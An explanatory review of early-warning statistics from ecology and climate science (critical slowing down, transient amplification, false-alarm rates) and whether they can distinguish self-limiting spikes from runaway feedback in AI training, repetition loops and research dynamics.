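# Early-warning indicators and AI feedback loops: can they tell a passing spike from a runaway?

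## Spikes, runaways and the warning signs proposed to tell them apart

Early-warning indicators are statistics that researchers compute from a series of measurements to find out whether a system is losing its stability. Ecologists and climate scientists developed them for systems that can change abruptly and may be hard to change back, such as a clear lake that turns murky, a fishery that collapses, or an ocean current that shuts down. The point at which such a change becomes unavoidable is called a tipping point. The indicators are appealing largely because researchers can use them without a detailed model of the system, as long as they have a long enough record of it.

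*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026), which treats the arrival of artificial general intelligence as an evolutionary shock, recommends developing indicators like those for tipping points to detect "runaway feedback dynamics" before they become entrenched. The idea is natural because AI systems sit in feedback loops, in which a system's output changes its own later input. In reinforcement learning, as *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes it, training continually pushes a model towards outputs that a grader scores highly, and the changed model then produces the next outputs for grading. A deployed model also reads its own earlier output as it writes. In reasoning models, according to *Circular Reasoning* (2026), repeated text attracts more and more of the model's attention, which makes further repetition more likely. AI systems also help with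 the research that produces their successors, a loop that Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) analyses mathematically.

In any of these loops, a measured quantity such as a training score, the share of repeated text or the pace of research can rise sharply. Someone then has to judge whether the rise is a self-limiting spike, which ends or levels off through the system's own dynamics, or a runaway, which keeps feeding itself unless someone intervenes.

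### Why the first rounds mislead

The loop gain is the size of a change after one trip round the loop, divided by its size before. With gain g, a disturbance of size 1 comes back as g, then g², then g³, and the total effect is the sum 1 + g + g² + …, with each round adding a term.

With a gain of 0.9, the first three rounds contribute 1, 0.9 and 0.81, a total of 2.71, and the total never passes 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. With a gain of 1.1, the first three rounds contribute 1, 1.1 and 1.21, a total of 3.31, and the total grows without limit. The two totals are 6.5 and 15.9 after ten rounds, and 9.9 and about 1,164 after fifty, but after three rounds the second is only 22% larger than the first.

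An observer could ignore the totals and compare each contribution with the one before it, since their ratio is the gain. This works immediately if the measurements are free of noise, but noise can easily make it fail. Suppose the true gain is 0.9, and the observer measures the second contribution 10% too low (0.81 instead of 0.9) and the third 10% too high (0.891 instead of 0.81). The measured ratio is then 1.1, so a disturbance that is dying out looks like a runaway.

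Nor does the gain have to stay where it started. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains an example from reinforcement learning, with an equation. The training method, GRPO, has a model make several attempts at the same task and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. A behaviour with above-average scores gains weight in every batch, and while it is still rare it spreads roughly exponentially. The reward itself follows

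dR/dt = κησ,

where κη is a constant of the training recipe and σ is the standard deviation of the scores within a group. The reward climbs only as fast as the remaining spread allows. When all the attempts score alike there is no spread left, and the climb ends near the level of the best result the model could already reach in several tries. The developers fitted the constant to a single run and compared the resulting predictions with 318 others or so that they had on hand, which makes this one of the better-documented self-limiting rises in AI training.

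Every real process levels off somewhere. A behaviour cannot take up more than 100% of a model's attempts, and even an accelerating research effort eventually meets physical limits. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) discusses, among other questions, how far AI progress could go before that happens. If "runaway" meant endless growth, nothing would qualify, and the word would be useless to anyone deciding whether to stop a training run. A claim of runaway therefore needs a range and a period. For example, it might state that a behaviour now in 1% of attempts will keep reinforcing itself until it passes 90%, within the next 500 training steps, unless someone intervenes. The same curve may be a runaway over that range and a self-limiting rise over a longer one.

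The period matters because gain measures how much a change is multiplied in each round of the loop, not how long the round takes. At a gain of 1.1, a change doubles in a little over seven rounds, which is about a week if a round takes a day and about seven years if it takes a year. Forethought calls the period the generation time and gives it a pivotal role in the research loop. In the same analysis, Forethought points out that growth can be faster than exponential without heading for a vertical asymptote (a date at which the curve would reach infinity), although people tend to equate the two.

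### Nearing a threshold, crossing it, and stopping

People watching a steep curve often treat three questions as one: whether the system is nearing a threshold, whether it has already crossed one, and whether the current rise will stop. A threshold here is what mathematicians call a bifurcation, a point in the system's conditions at which a stable state appears, disappears or becomes unstable.

These questions can have different answers. A lake that takes in phosphorus year after year may be close to its threshold while the water is still clear and no measurement looks alarming. After the lake crosses the threshold, the algae multiply, but their growth stops once the lake settles into a murkier stable state. A loop with a steady gain of 0.9 can turn a disturbance of 1 into a total of nearly 10 without crossing any threshold.

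Ecologists and climate scientists built their indicators to detect whether a threshold is near. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, distinguish this task from change-point analysis, which searches past data to find whether and when a shift happened, and which they consider of little use for advance detection. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review of the ecological work, conclude that the signals give information about the approach to instability but not about the timing, size or nature of the coming change.

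Whether a rise already under way will stop depends on the loop gain at levels the system has not yet reached. Statistics on how the system fluctuated around its earlier resting state give only indirect evidence about that gain.

### Critical slowing down

Most of the indicators rest on one effect, critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as its stable state gets closer to losing stability. Global Tipping Points (2023), a report on abrupt change in the Earth system, explains this with a ball in a bowl. When the sides are steep, a pushed ball rolls back quickly, but as the bowl gets shallower, the same push sends the ball further and it takes longer to return. At the tipping point the bowl has flattened out and the ball leaves it, though a chance push may send it over the edge before then.

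In practice nobody sees the bowl, only the ball, jostled by random knocks. The mathematics shows how to infer the steepness of the sides from the ball's movements. Close to the resting state, the pull back is roughly proportional to the distance from it, whatever the pull looks like further out. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) derives the standard indicators from this approximation, and Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, apply it to an ocean current. In one common notation the equation is

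dX = −kX dt + s dW.

X is the distance from the resting state, k is the restoring rate (the steepness of the bowl), s is the strength of the knocks, and dW is a purely random increment. Without the knocks, a disturbance would shrink as e^(−kt), so 1/k is the typical recovery time.

The pull affects two measurable quantities, the variance of X and its lag-1 autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each measurement and the one before it. The knocks add variance at a rate of s² per unit of time, and the pull removes it at a rate of 2k times the current variance. These rates balance when the variance equals s²/(2k), so a weaker pull means a larger variance. After one time unit, a fraction e^(−k) of any displacement remains, so measurements one time unit apart have a lag-1 autocorrelation of e^(−k).

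If k falls from 0.5 to 0.1 while the knocks stay the same, the recovery time grows from 2 units to 10, the variance rises fivefold, and the autocorrelation rises from 0.61 to 0.90. The last row of the table shows that stronger knocks alone produce the same rise in variance, with no loss of stability, but leave the autocorrelation unchanged. This is why researchers like to have both indicators.

| Case | k | s² | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
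|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep bowl | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Shallow bowl | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Steep bowl, stronger knocks | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0.61 |

Early-warning indicators respond late even at a fold, the bifurcation that suits them best and the one assumed in most of this literature. At a fold, a stable and an unstable state meet and vanish. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025) derives the restoring rate for the fold's standard form as k = 2√μ, where μ is the remaining distance to the threshold. For k to fall from 0.5 to 0.1, which raises the variance fivefold, μ has to shrink from 0.0625 to 0.0025, a drop of 96%.

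In a simple loop that is in a stable state and measured once per trip, the autocorrelation e^(−k) is also the loop gain, the fraction of a disturbance that survives the trip. An autocorrelation of 0.90 then means a gain of 0.90, and slowing down means that the gain is rising towards one. This is an idealisation, with one variable and a fixed delay, but it shows the method's limit. Above a gain of one, k is negative, so disturbances grow and the variance never settles at a value. The formulas describe fluctuations around a stable state, and there are [further conditions](#) on how slowly the surroundings must change.

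### From a record to an alarm

In *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) set out the procedure that most later studies follow and demonstrated it on a simulated population under harvesting. They raised the grazing rate steadily over 1,000 time steps, and the population collapsed at about step 970.

1. They kept only the record up to step 970 and checked that the measurements were evenly spaced.
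2. They detrended it, which means fitting a smooth curve through the data and subtracting it, because a drift in the average can mimic slowing down.
3. They slid a window of 485 points, half the record, along what remained, one step at a time, and computed the autocorrelation and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) inside each window.
4. They tested whether these values trended upwards, using Kendall's tau.

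Kendall's tau compares every value in a series with every later one. It is the number of pairs that rise minus the number that fall, divided by the total number of pairs. The series 1, 3, 2, 4 has six pairs, five rising and one falling, so tau is 4/6, or 0.67. Tau is +1 for a series that always rises, −1 for one that always falls, and about 0 for one without a trend. Tau for the autocorrelation in the simulated population was 0.94.

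A tau of 0.94 is impressive only if chance rarely produces a value that high. Neighbouring windows share nearly all their data, so the indicator drifts smoothly even when the system isn't changing, and the drift can look like a trend. *On the robustness of Mann-Kendall tests used to forecast critical transitions* (Gamot, Thibeau--Sutre and Van Dooren, 2026) shows that this overlap makes the standard significance test for tau unreliable. When each window covers half the record, a test designed to give false positives 5% of the time gives them more than half the time. Dakos and colleagues used a safer check. They fitted a stationary random process to the detrended record, generated 1,000 artificial records from it, and counted how many had a trend at least as strong as the real one. Global Tipping Points' *Temporal methods* (2023) recommends looking for a rise in both variance and autocorrelation,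 and describes repeating the analysis with other windows and detrending methods.

The first two steps are awkward for someone facing a spike in an AI system. One cuts off the record before the jump, and the other subtracts any smooth rise that is left. Together they remove the climb that prompted the worry and leave only the small fluctuations around the trend.

The demonstration also used a record already known to end in collapse. Boettiger and Hastings object that much of the field tested its methods on such records and so overlooked false positives. Judging an alarm requires records both with and without a transition. The detection rate is the share of transitions that raise an alarm beforehand, and the false-alarm rate is the share of cases without a transition that raise one. A more sensitive alarm increases both rates, so setting the alarm level involves a trade-off. To compare indicators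 without fixing a level, researchers use the AUC, the area under the curve that plots this trade-off. It equals the chance that the indicator ranks a random case with a transition above a random case without one. A perfect signal scores 1, and a signal no better than random scores 0.5 (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013, *Early warning signals*).

None of these figures gives the chance that a particular alarm is true, because that also depends on how common real transitions are. For example, an indicator with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% raises 40 true alarms and 10 false ones in a test set of 50 runaways and 50 harmless spikes. Among 1,000 spikes of which 50 are runaways, it raises the same 40 true alarms but 190 false ones, so only about one alarm in six is right. Balanced test sets are common for good reasons, and *Circular Reasoning* uses them for its detector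 of repetitive loops, but they overstate how often an alarm will be right when most of the cases it meets in use are harmless.

Lead time, the time between an alarm and the event it warns of, has to be measured separately from detection. A sliding window shortens it because each value averages over the past. With a 50-year window, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen assign the value from the window ending in 2020 to the year 1995. An alarm can also score well on detection and have no lead time. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) compares alarms for language models that fall into repeating themselves. Every method raised an alarm on at least 81% of the failed responses, but the simple measures of repetition first fired well after the repetition had begun, and none of the baseline methods warned in advance much more often than random alarms. Probes, which read the model's internal states, gave the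 earliest warnings on every model. On two of the models, Apertus and Llama, they were the only method to warn before the failure more than half the time.

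## What the theory of tipping points predicts, and when it does not apply

The formulas for variance and autocorrelation describe a ball jostled by random knocks in a bowl that slowly gets shallower. Systems that do not fit this picture may collapse without slowing down first, or slow down with no collapse ahead, so even perfect measurements of the indicators would mislead. Boettiger and colleagues distinguish these cases from ordinary statistical error, in which a real signal is too weak to detect in a short record.

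### What the indicators assume

Reading a rise in the indicators as the approach of a threshold depends on six conditions.

1. The system has a stable state and stays close to it. The formulas do not cover a system that is still settling down or has already left.
2. Conditions change slowly and steadily. The system needs time to settle before conditions move on, and the observer needs time to collect enough fluctuations at each stage.
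3. A bifurcation lies ahead, of a kind at which the restoring rate falls gradually to zero. The record cannot establish this by itself, so Global Tipping Points (2023) asks for independent evidence, from theory, models or the distant past, that the system can tip at all.
4. The random knocks are small and keep the same character. Large knocks can throw the system out of its state early, and a change in the knocks can move the indicators while stability stays the same.
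5. The measured variable reflects the direction in which the system is weakening. A system with many variables may weaken in only one direction and stay firm in all the others.
6. The record is long, complete and evenly sampled. Filling in missing values interferes with the indicators, and so does a change of instrument. A more precise sensor raises the autocorrelation and lowers the variance, so indicators that move in opposite directions may point to the sensor.

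Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026) explain in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* that the theory requires disturbances to vary much faster than the system recovers, and the system to recover much faster than conditions change. In *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026) estimated how much faster the system must recover. They simulated a system approaching a fold, stopped each run before the threshold, and compared these runs with others in which conditions stayed fixed. The indicators distinguished the two groups only when the system's response time was less than about a tenth of the time scale on which conditions changed. With a badly chosen window, the limit could fall below a hundredth.

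This rules out some prominent uses. For warming over 50 years, Clarke and colleagues roughly estimate the ratio at 0.3 to 6 for the Atlantic overturning circulation and 1 to 4 for the Amazon rainforest. To get around the problem, they also tested computing the variance across many places at one moment, which needs no sliding window. In their model, this method kept some predictive skill up to a ratio of about 1. It failed when the places were so strongly linked that they moved together, because measuring the same fluctuation in more places adds no information.

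The condition on noise applies to how long disturbances last as well as how strong they are. Stronger disturbances raise only the variance, but longer-lasting ones raise both variance and autocorrelation. For example, a system might have a restoring rate of 1 and disturbances of constant variance whose typical duration grows from 0.5 to 2 time units. By the formulas in Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's 2026 paper, the system's variance doubles and its autocorrelation over one time unit rises from 0.60 to 0.85, even though its stability has not changed. Global Tipping Points suggests computing the same indicators for whatever drives the system, such as the rainfall over a forest, to see whether the change began there.

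### Noise, speed and shocks

*Probability of noise and rate-induced tipping* (Ritchie and Sieber, 2016) follows a common classification of tipping events. Early-warning indicators suit bifurcation-induced tipping, in which conditions change slowly until a system's stable state disappears. Systems can also tip while the stable state still exists.

In noise-induced tipping, a rare series of random shocks pushes the system over the rim of the bowl. When the noise is weak, the escape rate is roughly proportional to e^(−ΔU/D), where ΔU is the height of the rim above the bottom and D measures the noise strength. If ΔU/D is 10, doubling D makes escapes about 150 times as frequent but doesn't change the bowl's shape or the recovery time. Even if the noise stays constant, the system will eventually escape, and no one can predict when from the earlier fluctuations.

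Ice cores provide a possible example. Boettiger and colleagues describe a study that found no slowing down before 25 abrupt climate changes in the last glacial period and attributed the changes to chance, though a later analysis reached a different conclusion. The two mechanisms can also act together, since a weakened system is easier to knock out of its state. An indicator may then correctly show that the risk is growing without showing when the jump will come.

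Rate-induced tipping happens when the stable state moves faster than the system can follow. The equation

x' = (x + λ)² − 1,

where x' is the rate of change of x, gives a simple example. For any fixed value of λ, there is a stable state at x = −λ − 1 with a restoring rate of 2, so no value of λ is dangerous in itself. But if λ rises at a constant speed r, the system trails behind its moving stable state and settles at a point where the restoring rate is only 2√(1 − r). The rate is 1 at a speed of 0.75 and 0.2 at a speed of 0.99. Above a speed of 1 the system cannot keep up, and x escapes.

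Ritchie and Sieber report that variance and autocorrelation rose in a prototype model before its closest approach to the critical speed, even though no state loses stability here. The example above may explain the rise, since the lag pushes the system towards the rim, where the pull is weaker. An observer can use this warning only if the speed builds up gradually, because a sudden acceleration leaves no time to measure the fluctuations.

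Outside shocks give no warning of this kind either. Boettiger and colleagues cite lakes that switched between high and low cover of an invasive water plant because floods kept resetting them. They also mention a model of coastal animals with drifting larvae, in which the population takes thousands of years to reach equilibrium. Along the way, it can switch between regular cycles and chaos within a few years, with no change in conditions. Someone with a few decades of data would mistake this temporary change for a lasting shift.

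### Falling indicators before a collapse

The indicators can also move the wrong way. Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, consider a bowl that gets narrower but keeps its depth. If its width shrinks by a factor of c, the restoring rate grows by c² and the variance falls by c², so the system looks more stable. Yet escapes become c² times as fast, because the fluctuations shrink only in proportion to the distance to the rim, while the system makes more attempts to reach it in the same time. With c = 2, the variance drops to a quarter, and the chance of escape within 25 time units equals the earlier chance within 100.

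Titus and colleagues give the ecological example of a population losing territory to a competitor. It has a stable size of 2.5β and a point of no return at 1.5β, where β measures the territory it holds. As β shrinks, both sizes fall and the gap between them, which equals β, narrows. The restoring rate rises, so the fluctuations also shrink, but only in proportion to the square root of β. At the noise level they used, the point of no return lies about 5.2 standard deviations below the stable size when β = 1, but only 2.6 when β = 0.25. In 5,000 simulated populations, variance and autocorrelation dropped by more than half, and every population had collapsed by time 871.

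A narrowing bowl can also get deeper, in which case falling variance does mean more stability. If the bowl flattens as it narrows, the two effects can cancel and leave no trend. Titus and colleagues conclude that neither rising nor falling indicators can be interpreted without a faithful model of the system. This is a serious limitation because the method is meant to work without one.

Variance and autocorrelation do not always move together. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model of a chaotic prey population that dies out when predation passes a threshold. As predation approaches that threshold, variance falls while autocorrelation rises, which looks much like the effect of a new sensor.

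### Rising indicators before a harmless change

Definitions of a tipping point often include abruptness and irreversibility, as Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) note in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*. Slowing down implies neither. Consider

x' = μ − 0.1x − x³,

where μ stands for outside conditions. For every μ there is exactly one stable state, so there is no threshold anywhere, and reversing μ always brings x back along the same path. The restoring rate at the stable state is 0.1 + 3x². As μ rises from −1.1 to 0, x moves from −1 to 0 and the restoring rate drops from 3.1 to 0.1, so under weak noise the variance grows 31-fold. If μ keeps rising, the variance falls again.

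While the variance is rising, it looks like the approach to a threshold. Once it has peaked and fallen smoothly, it is clear that there was no threshold. Boettiger and colleagues list further cases in which a bifurcation does lie ahead but the change is gradual, such as a steady population that begins to oscillate, at first by tiny amounts. In an experiment they cite, water fleas on a shrinking food supply showed the warning signs before dying out, but in the model behind that experiment the population declines smoothly to zero, with no sudden drop.

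### When other variables drown the signal

Most real systems have many variables, and the one that somebody happens to measure usually mixes several of them. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen examine the simplest version in their 2026 paper: a measurement Z that combines a direction X, which is weakening on the way to a fold, with a direction Y, which stays stable. The variance of Z is

σ_X²/(4√μ) + σ_Y²/(2β).

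Here μ is the remaining distance to the threshold, β is now the restoring rate of Y, and σ_X and σ_Y are the strengths of the noise that each direction contributes. The first term grows without limit as μ approaches zero, so the signal always appears eventually, unless the measurement misses X entirely. The second term stays constant and can be much larger than the first when the system is far from the threshold.

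The table applies this formula to a system that starts at μ = 0.5, with β = 1 and an alarm that goes off when the variance is 50% above its starting value.

| Noise from the stable direction, relative to the weakening one | Distance to the threshold left at the alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Equal | 21% |
| 10 times as strong | 0.02% |

In the last case the warning is useless, because even a small disturbance would tip the system first. The problem in the middle case is less obvious. An observer who did not know about Y would estimate from the variance that 44% of the distance remained, when only 21% did.

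Y can represent any number of stable directions together, so the problem remains in larger systems. Choosing the right variable is also hard. In a model of juvenile fish, adult fish and their predators that Boettiger and colleagues describe, the indicators rose before the collapse only in the juvenile population, and only when the random disturbances affected the juveniles alone. When the same noise affected all three groups, none of them showed a signal. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that the absence of a warning is not evidence that a system is far from a transition.

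### Transient amplification

All the cases so far concern what comes before a change. Transient amplification concerns the rise itself. It is the temporary growth of a disturbance in a system that is stable in the long run, and it is the closest formal match to a self-limiting spike. It needs at least two variables with lopsided links between them, as in this pair of equations:

x' = −x + 10y
y' = −2y

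On its own, x decays at a rate of 1 and y at a rate of 2, so every disturbance eventually dies out. But if y starts at 1 and x at 0, then x = 10(e^(−t) − e^(−2t)), which climbs steeply at first.

| Time | y | x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 1.92 |
| 0.69 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The peak comes at t = ln 2, about 0.69, when x is two and a half times as large as the disturbance that set it off. The system has no self-reinforcing feedback, because y adds to x but x has no effect on y. The early values of x give little indication of where its rise will end, whereas y shrinks from the start.

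The climb happens because the starting point is the sum of two decaying patterns whose x values cancel at first. One pattern has x = 10 and y = 0 and fades at a rate of 1. The other has x = −10 and y = 1 and fades at a rate of 2, so the negative x value disappears sooner and leaves the positive one. Mathematicians call a system non-normal when its natural patterns are not at right angles to each other, and here they lie almost along the same line. The number κ measures how far the patterns are from right angles, and is 1 for a normal system and about 20 in this example.

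In *Illusions of Criticality*, Troude, Lera and colleagues (2024) argue that such systems produce the full set of warning signs even when no threshold is near. They show that a large class of stable non-normal systems reduces to two directions, one of which strongly drives the other, and that temporary growth becomes possible once κ passes a critical value. In the example this value is 5.8, which corresponds to replacing the 10 in the first equation with about 2.8. Above it, ordinary noise occasionally pushes the system along the driving direction, and a large excursion follows. During such an excursion, a standard analysis gives a restoring rate close to zero. They call these episodes pseudo-bifurcations.

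The usual indicators also respond to a stronger link between x and y. If independent knocks of strength 1 hit both variables and the link grows from 0 to 10, the variance of x rises from 0.5 to 8.8, and its autocorrelation over one time unit rises from 0.37 to 0.59. An analyst looking for rising trends would report that the system was losing stability, even though neither decay rate had changed.

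Troude and colleagues also compared simulations of four systems approaching genuine bifurcations with a simulation of one stable system in which κ increased. The trends in variance and restoring rate were strikingly similar. The agreement in variance is weaker evidence than it seems, because they chose the increase in κ to produce it. The comparison shows that a stable system can produce trends like those of a system nearing a bifurcation, but not how often this happens.

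The imitation is also limited, because in Troude and colleagues' formula the autocorrelation at any fixed lag levels off as κ increases. They prove that the correlation time grows without bound, but they define it by how fast the correlation drops at the very shortest lags. In the example, the autocorrelation over one time unit cannot exceed 0.60 however strong the link becomes, whereas near a real bifurcation it would approach 1. Checking longer lags should therefore help if the record is long enough to measure them.

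Their own method for telling the two apart fits a matrix of interactions to simultaneous measurements of many variables. It then finds the pair of directions with the strongest one-way drive and estimates κ from the ratio of the drive in one direction to the drive in the other. Two further signs of amplification are that the driving direction moves before the rest of the system and that the excursions follow similar loops each time instead of wandering at random.

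They applied this method to recordings of an epilepsy patient's brain activity, taken with 23 electrodes at 256 measurements per second. During a 40-second seizure, κ rose sharply and the regular loops appeared. The driving direction led the average signal by about 0.1 seconds. Across six seizures in the same patient, κ was higher on average during the seizure than before it.

These recordings support the idea that seizures involve transient amplification, but they offer little evidence that it can be used for early warning. κ rose at seizure onset and the loops were absent beforehand, so neither would have given a warning in time. The lead of a tenth of a second occurred within a seizure, so it could not have predicted the seizure. The data also come from a single patient and cannot rule out a real threshold.

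That last problem affects the whole method. As a system approaches a bifurcation, the critical value of κ falls towards 1, so any system with more than one variable first passes through a phase of transient amplification. A high κ therefore does not rule out an approaching bifurcation. The method also reduces the system to two directions, which assumes that a single pair dominates, and the fitted matrix describes only linear dynamics and is sensitive to noise.

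A linear model like the one in the example also guarantees that x comes back down, because it has no other stable state. If we add a second stable state whose basin begins at x = 2, the same disturbance may push the system into it. *Phase Transitions Without Instability* (2025) extends the argument to such escapes from states that remain stable. *Critical-like growth in non-critical transitions* (2026) describes the milder outcome in epidemic models, where the asymmetric link between susceptible and infected people allows cases to grow for a while even though the outbreak never crosses its threshold.

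### Crossing a threshold and coming back

A system that has crossed a threshold can still return to its earlier state if conditions improve soon enough. Just past a fold, the stable state no longer exists, but the system drifts away from where it was very slowly at first. In the standard form x' = R + x², where R is the amount by which conditions exceed the threshold, the system takes about π/√R time units to pass through the region around the former stable state. For R = 0.01, that is about 31 time units.

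Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, worked out how soon. For a smooth, slow overshoot shaped like a parabola, the system avoids tipping if

d·R·t² ≤ 16.

Here R is the largest excess over the threshold and t is the time spent above it. The constant d is the squared restoring rate divided by the distance to the threshold, both measured just before the crossing. In the standard form d equals 4, so an overshoot of 0.01 is safe for up to 20 time units and an overshoot of 0.04 is safe for up to 10.

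Besides warning of a threshold, the autocorrelation can be used here to estimate the restoring rate. If it was 0.9 between successive measurements before the crossing, and conditions then exceed the threshold by as much as they had earlier fallen short of it, the rule allows about 40 measurement intervals above the threshold. However, this calculation requires knowing where the threshold is, which cannot be determined from the indicators.

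Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, applied the rule to simple climate models. In one model, the threshold for the Atlantic overturning circulation is 4°C of global warming. A path that peaked 1°C above the threshold and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C of warming cut the flow from 9 units to 2, and the flow stayed low. A path that peaked 2°C above the threshold but settled within 1,150 years weakened the flow strongly, but the flow later recovered. Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *To tip or not to tip*, propose a definition of tipping that requires a persistent change, and under it only the first path would count.

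In these models, the system recovers because people bring warming back down. The same mathematics would describe a self-limiting spike if the system's own dynamics pushed conditions back below the threshold. In a slow system, an alarm can still be useful after the threshold is crossed. The modelled ice cap and ocean circulation could withstand overshoots lasting centuries, while the monsoon and the Amazon forest could withstand only decades or years.

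The inverse-square law overestimates how long an overshoot can safely last when its assumptions don't hold. Enache, Kozak and colleagues (2024) found in *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* that the safe time for large overshoots shrinks faster than the law predicts. Noise replaces the sharp boundary between safe and unsafe overshoots with a probability of tipping. If conditions change slowly enough relative to the noise, an overshoot that would otherwise have been safe is almost certain to cause tipping.

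## False-alarm rates in simulations and controlled experiments

Most of the usable figures on false alarms come from simulations and small laboratory populations, where researchers already know whether a transition is coming.

### Error rates when the theory holds

Boettiger and Hastings worked with three records that had been used to study early warning. The first was a simulated population, sampled 40 times while its death rate slowly increased. The second was a set of 16 measurements of water fleas that experimenters were driving towards a crash. The third was a series of 121 points from an Antarctic ice core, leading up to a glaciation.

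They fitted two models to each record. In the stable model the restoring rate is constant. In the deteriorating model it depends on a quantity r that falls steadily,

r_t = r₀ − mt,

and the system reaches a fold when r hits zero. With m = 0 nothing deteriorates. They then used each fitted model to generate 500 artificial records, which gave them 1,000 per data set, half of them heading for a fold and half not.

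They tried two kinds of alarm on these records. One was the usual trend statistic, Kendall's tau, for the variance in a sliding window. For the other, they fitted both models again to every artificial record and computed

δ = 2(log L₁ − log L₀),

where L₁ and L₀ are the likelihoods of the record under the deteriorating and the stable model. A large δ means that deterioration explains the record much better.

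| Record | False alarms at 90% detection: variance | False alarms at 90% detection: model-based | Detection at 5% false alarms: variance | Detection at 5% false alarms: model-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 49% | 55% | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 81% | 35% | 5.0% | 34% |
| Ice core | 93% | 0% | 5.4% | 100% |

An alarm that goes off at random in 90% of cases detects 90% of transitions and has a false-alarm rate of 90%, so variance was no better than guessing on the ice-core record. Tau values ranged over almost the whole scale whether or not a fold was approaching, and one stable simulation produced a tau of 0.7 for autocorrelation by chance.

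The likelihood method uses more of the record than the sliding-window method. A sliding window combines the fluctuations within it into one value, and tau then uses only the order of those values, not how much they rose. The likelihood is calculated from the probability of each measurement given the one before. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no test between two fully specified hypotheses detects more at a given false-alarm rate than a comparison of likelihoods. The guarantee is weaker here because the models' parameters have to be estimated, and for the simulated population, variance did slightly better than the likelihood method at 90% detection.

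The model-based test also had an advantage, because the artificial records came from the same two models that it compares. Its perfect score on the ice core means that 121 points are enough to tell those two models apart, not that the climate was approaching a fold. The poor results for variance are more worrying because Boettiger and Hastings gave both methods what they call a "best-case scenario", in which every deteriorating record was approaching the kind of threshold that the theory assumes.

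### Testing only on records that ended in collapse

Researchers make a different error when they test an indicator only on records chosen because something collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare it to a mistake in a Californian criminal case. An expert witness calculated that a random person had less than one chance in 12 million of matching the culprit's description. The lower court convicted a man who matched, but the state's Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1968. Several innocent people in a population of millions may match, so the chance that a matching person is innocent may not be small, even though any one innocent person is very unlikely to match.

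To see whether early-warning research had the same problem, Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that recovers from small losses but dies out if it falls below a certain size. They kept all conditions constant, so no threshold was approaching. Even so, 266 of the simulated populations collapsed by chance. They cut each of these records off just before the population fell below that size and computed the usual indicators. Rising variance and autocorrelation were more common in these records than in the simulations as a whole.

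To collapse by chance, a population has to cross the danger zone quickly, because the pull towards its stable size is strong. This takes a run of losses. During the run, each value resembles the one before, which raises the autocorrelation, and the values move far from the average, which raises the variance. If the run fills much of the last window, both indicators rise at the end of the record.

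These alarms should count as false even though the populations did collapse, because collapse was still unlikely at the time of the alarm and most populations that drifted as far would have recovered. Cutting the record off earlier doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows exactly where the run toward collapse begins, and in a system that really is deteriorating, an earlier cut removes part of the signal.

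The model-based test did not show this bias, as its estimate of m did not differ from zero in any of the 266 cases, but Boettiger and Hastings warn against concluding that it is immune. They trust replication as the remedy, with experimenters running many copies of a system and counting the alarms in all of them. A collection of AI training runs chosen for study because they went wrong would have the same bias as the 266 collapsed populations.

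### Growth that sets off the alarm by itself

Transient amplification can cause false alarms in a stable system, but so can ordinary growth. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, simulated six shapes of growth and six of decay, including linear, exponential and logistic curves. They added random noise that was either constant in size or proportional to the value. None of these systems can undergo a critical transition, so every alarm is false. In 11 of the 24 combinations of curve and noise, both the standard deviation and the autocorrelation clearly increased.

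Their exponential curve shows how this happens. It rises from 0.37 to 1 over 10,000 steps, with noise of constant standard deviation 0.01, and the window covers 500 steps. Within a window the curve is nearly a straight line, and a line that rises by h has a variance of h²/12. In the first window h is about 0.019, so the curve adds 0.00003 to the noise variance of 0.0001. In the last window h is about 0.049, so the curve adds 0.0002. The total variance more than doubles. The autocorrelation is roughly the curve's share of the total variance, so it rises too, from about 0.23 to 0.66.

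Jäger and Füllsack tried several safeguards. Subtracting the average of each window did not help, because shifting all the values by the same amount changes neither variance nor autocorrelation. Rescaling the whole series also failed. Detrending removed every false alarm, whether they subtracted a straight line from each window, a fifth-order polynomial from the whole series or a moving average of the previous 50 steps. In the global surface temperature record, both indicators rose in the raw data, but neither rose after detrending.

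This was an easy test for detrending because the curves were smooth and the noise was uncorrelated over time. Jäger and Füllsack leave open whether detrending also removes genuine warnings.

The most useful comparison for judging a spike is between the exponential and logistic growth curves. The exponential curve has no ceiling, while the logistic curve has a ceiling of 1 and had reached about 0.6 when the record ended. With constant noise, both curves set off the alarm before detrending and neither did afterwards, so the indicators did not distinguish a rise that would level off from one that would not.

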